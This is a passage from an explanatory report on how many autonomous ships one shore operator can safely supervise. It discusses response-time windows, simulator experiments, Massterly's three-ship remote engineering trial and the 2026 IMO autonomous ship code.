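For a small ferry in a canal, however, windows of 20 and 60 seconds are realistic, because leisure boats leave their berths only tens of metres from its route and the ferry is light enough to stop or turn quickly. An operator ashore may not be able to respond in the shorter window. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The eye-tracking data from the Oslo fjord recording supported the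 same conclusion. A company that expects 20-second emergencies should design the ferry to handle them without the operator.

These differences in timescale limit how far NTNU's results apply to merchant ships. If monitoring two extra ferries delays an operator by 10 seconds, that is half of a 20-second window but only 2 per cent of 8.1 minutes. Such a delay would matter little to an operator of merchant ships. But extra merchant ships might delay the operator by more than 10 seconds, since he would have to build up a picture of a large ship, its cargo and its surroundings after concentrating on another one. The ferry experiment can't show how long that would take.

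The captains' figures also allow a rough estimate of how one operator would handle two calls at once. Suppose two merchant ships call at the same moment, each with 8.1 minutes available, and the operator needs 3.1 minutes to understand each situation. He understands the second after 6.2 minutes, which leaves 1.9 minutes to act on it, less any time he spent steering the first ship. If he needed five minutes per ship, he would be too late for the second. One person might just manage two simultaneous emergencies on an average day, but the margin is too small to plan on.

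### What a simulator can do that a ship can't

Researchers cannot aim a boat at a passenger ferry to measure how quickly an operator reacts, so they have to wait for real collisions, and the wait can be extremely long. With three ships that each need help every two weeks, a double call would happen by coincidence about once in six and a half years. If an operator handled 59 double calls without a failure, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for MUNIN's trials. One such group of ships would take about 380 years to produce 59 double calls. Shared causes would shorten this to a few decades, which is still far too long for anyone who has to choose a ship count now.

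A simulator can produce 59 double calls in a few weeks and give every operator the same ones. Researchers can also choose at random how many ships each operator monitors. In a real fleet, a manager would sensibly give the most ships to the best operators, in the calmest waters. The records might then show fewer incidents with three ships than with one, even if extra ships made every operator perform worse.

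Simulator findings with a visible cause should carry over best to real centres. Some operators using MARIN's desk would take control of the wrong ship at sea too, whether or not they were bored or well trained. Operators at a working centre would also lose time searching for the right ship unless the display found it for them, though the delay would vary between centres.

### Massterly's trial with three ships

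Of the operations described here, Massterly's comes closest to having one operator monitor several ships. Massterly, a Norwegian joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, monitors three electric vessels from its centre in Horten. They are the container ship Yara Birkeland and the cargo vessels Marit and Therese, which belong to the grocery company ASKO and cross the Oslo fjord between Horten and Moss.

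Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Chief-to-Shore project began in November 2024. The project received approval for shore-based operation of one ship in July 2025, and of two ships per operator in October 2025. In February 2026, after internal tests, it began a trial in which one technician, Kenneth Vestly, supervised three ships at once.

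He took over the job of the chief engineer, who looks after the machinery. The project moves that job ashore, as its name suggests. Kongsberg Maritime says the person ashore monitors and controls systems including the power management system, the ballast water system and the deck machinery. Under its plan for the tests, the captain and the navigator would stay aboard each ship, in constant contact with the centre by radio and video. Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore* names the captain and the navigator who were aboard Therese on the first day with three ships.

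The trial therefore tests a different task from most of the simulator experiments, in which participants had to keep ships from colliding or running aground. Vestly could leave that to the people on three bridges. His work was closer to handling the engine faults in MUNIN's trials and the rudder failure at MARIN. It should also be easier for one person to do for several ships, because many engine faults leave more time to respond than a crossing boat does, and a crew aboard can look at the machine. Jarle Coll Blomhoff of DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, called remote machinery support a natural first step because automation already handles much of an engineer's work aboard.

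Vestly gave the crews much of the credit, telling Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". That is less encouraging for the next arrangement than for the present one, because nobody would be aboard to talk to. The crews are already small. According to Kongsberg, Yara Birkeland started with five people, went down to three, and would have two once the technician moved ashore.

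By June 2026 the arrangement seems to have become the ships' normal way of working. SINTEF reports that three ships operate without a chief engineer aboard, and that the chief engineer oversees all of them from the centre. The next goals are approval to move first the navigator and then the captain ashore. The three ships would sail under what SINTEF calls autonomous fleet management only after that. Marit still has two people aboard, who can take control if necessary, while the ship awaits final approval.

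SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime also took part in a demonstration on the Oslo fjord in late May 2026, as part of the European project SEAMLESS. In SINTEF's view, it showed that managing several ships as one fleet is feasible in real conditions. ETP-Logistics' *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) describes visitors watching the centre interact with autonomous vessels, but gives no number of ships per operator. A demonstration can show that the screens, data links and ships work together, but it is a poor test of the operator. The problem of expectation remains even with real ships, because the operator knows that the day is important and that people are watching.

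None of these accounts gives response times, numbers of missed alarms or workload scores. Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), a programme entry for a conference talk, repeats the three milestones and says the project is "proving" that engineering expertise can stay connected to the ship from shore. The milestones show that the authorities were willing to allow each step, but not how much harder the work became with the second or third ship.

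Even if response times were available, they would be difficult to compare, because the staff gained experience and summer turned to winter as the number of ships rose from one to three between July and February. Unchanged response times might mean that practice had hidden the effect of the extra ships, and slower ones might be due to the winter weather.

Massterly could separate these causes fairly easily while crews are still aboard. On randomly chosen days, the technician could supervise one, two or three ships, with colleagues covering the others. The system could record his response time to each alarm, and the crews could note every fault they noticed before he did. Ordinary alarms are common enough to give results within months, and the crews would catch any mistakes. Unlike the simulator experiments and the published milestones, this would combine random assignment with real ships and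 shifts, though it would not test collisions.

*Foundation models on the bridge*, a 2025 paper that predates Massterly's three-ship trial, stated that its authors knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The trial is a step towards such a demonstration, but with no performance figures and with navigators still aboard, it doesn't yet provide one.

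### What regulators require

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The code's text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

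The chapters on approval, manning, alerts and remote operation set no maximum number of ships per operator, leaving the decision to each ship's flag state, the country where it is registered. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum safe crew, even when one centre operates several ships. The centre must also draw up a master plan for who keeps watch over what, which every flag state involved must approve. A centre with ships under three flags could therefore need three governments to agree to the number of ships per operator.

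The number of ships does matter under the code, which gives the example of a centre approved for one ship that may need a new review if it wants to add a second. The Norwegian approvals were also gradual, with Massterly moving from one ship to two and then to a trial with three.

Several of the code's provisions deal with problems that the simulator experiments exposed. Operators should be able to judge which of several alerts is most urgent, and MUNIN's flags did not let them do this. A desk that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass all the alerts from one ship to another desk. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. Watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive, though the code has no guidance on how to do this for an operator whose ships seldom need help.

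The code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for the operator to become aware of the situation and take control, but it doesn't give a minimum time. This is reasonable because the code covers many kinds of ship, and ample time for a canal ferry would be far too little for a bulk carrier. But without a set minimum, each flag state has to decide what counts as ample, so a company could satisfy one government with evidence that another would reject.

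Under the code's testing requirements, systems should go through detailed simulation and trials of the complete system, and operators should take part in "real-case scenarios" before certification. These tests would not establish how many ships one operator can monitor, because the provisions don't require comparing different ship counts or testing with the highest number an operator would have. A company might therefore validate its desk with one ship at a time and argue that the results also apply to three.

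A flag state could close this gap by asking for measurements of how long after an alert a manoeuvre would still work, for the ship and waters in question, and how long operators, including the slow ones, need to respond at the proposed ship count. The captains' average of about three minutes would fit comfortably into eight minutes, but the slowest captain's ten would not. A rule based on the average would therefore approve ship counts at which some operators regularly respond too late.

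The ship count in such an approval could vary with the stage of the voyage. Porathe describes a schedule in which an operator might have six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy waters and only one during mooring. The software would send requests for help early enough to allow for the operator's expected response time at each stage. The master plan in the IMO code seems a natural place for such a schedule. But the experiments have compared ship counts under only a few conditions, so a company would still have to test most of the numbers in its schedule.

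Both the code and Porathe's proposals rely on the ship to protect itself when the operator is late. Under the code, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a planned fallback state, such as holding its position. A good fallback makes a slow response, or two ships calling at once, much less dangerous. But Hansa reported Porathe's warning that stopping or dropping anchor isn't always right, and the Viking Sky case shows how an automatic measure that protects an engine can endanger a ship. The fallback deserves as much testing as the operator, because the same storm will often cause both to fail.

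The rules will probably become stricter. IMO plans to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships in December 2026, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF expects a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code, followed in a few years by mandatory rules. If centres record response times and missed alarms during that period, regulators could use the data to limit how many ships one operator may monitor. Otherwise, they will have little evidence beyond a list of ships that one person has supervised without a reported accident.
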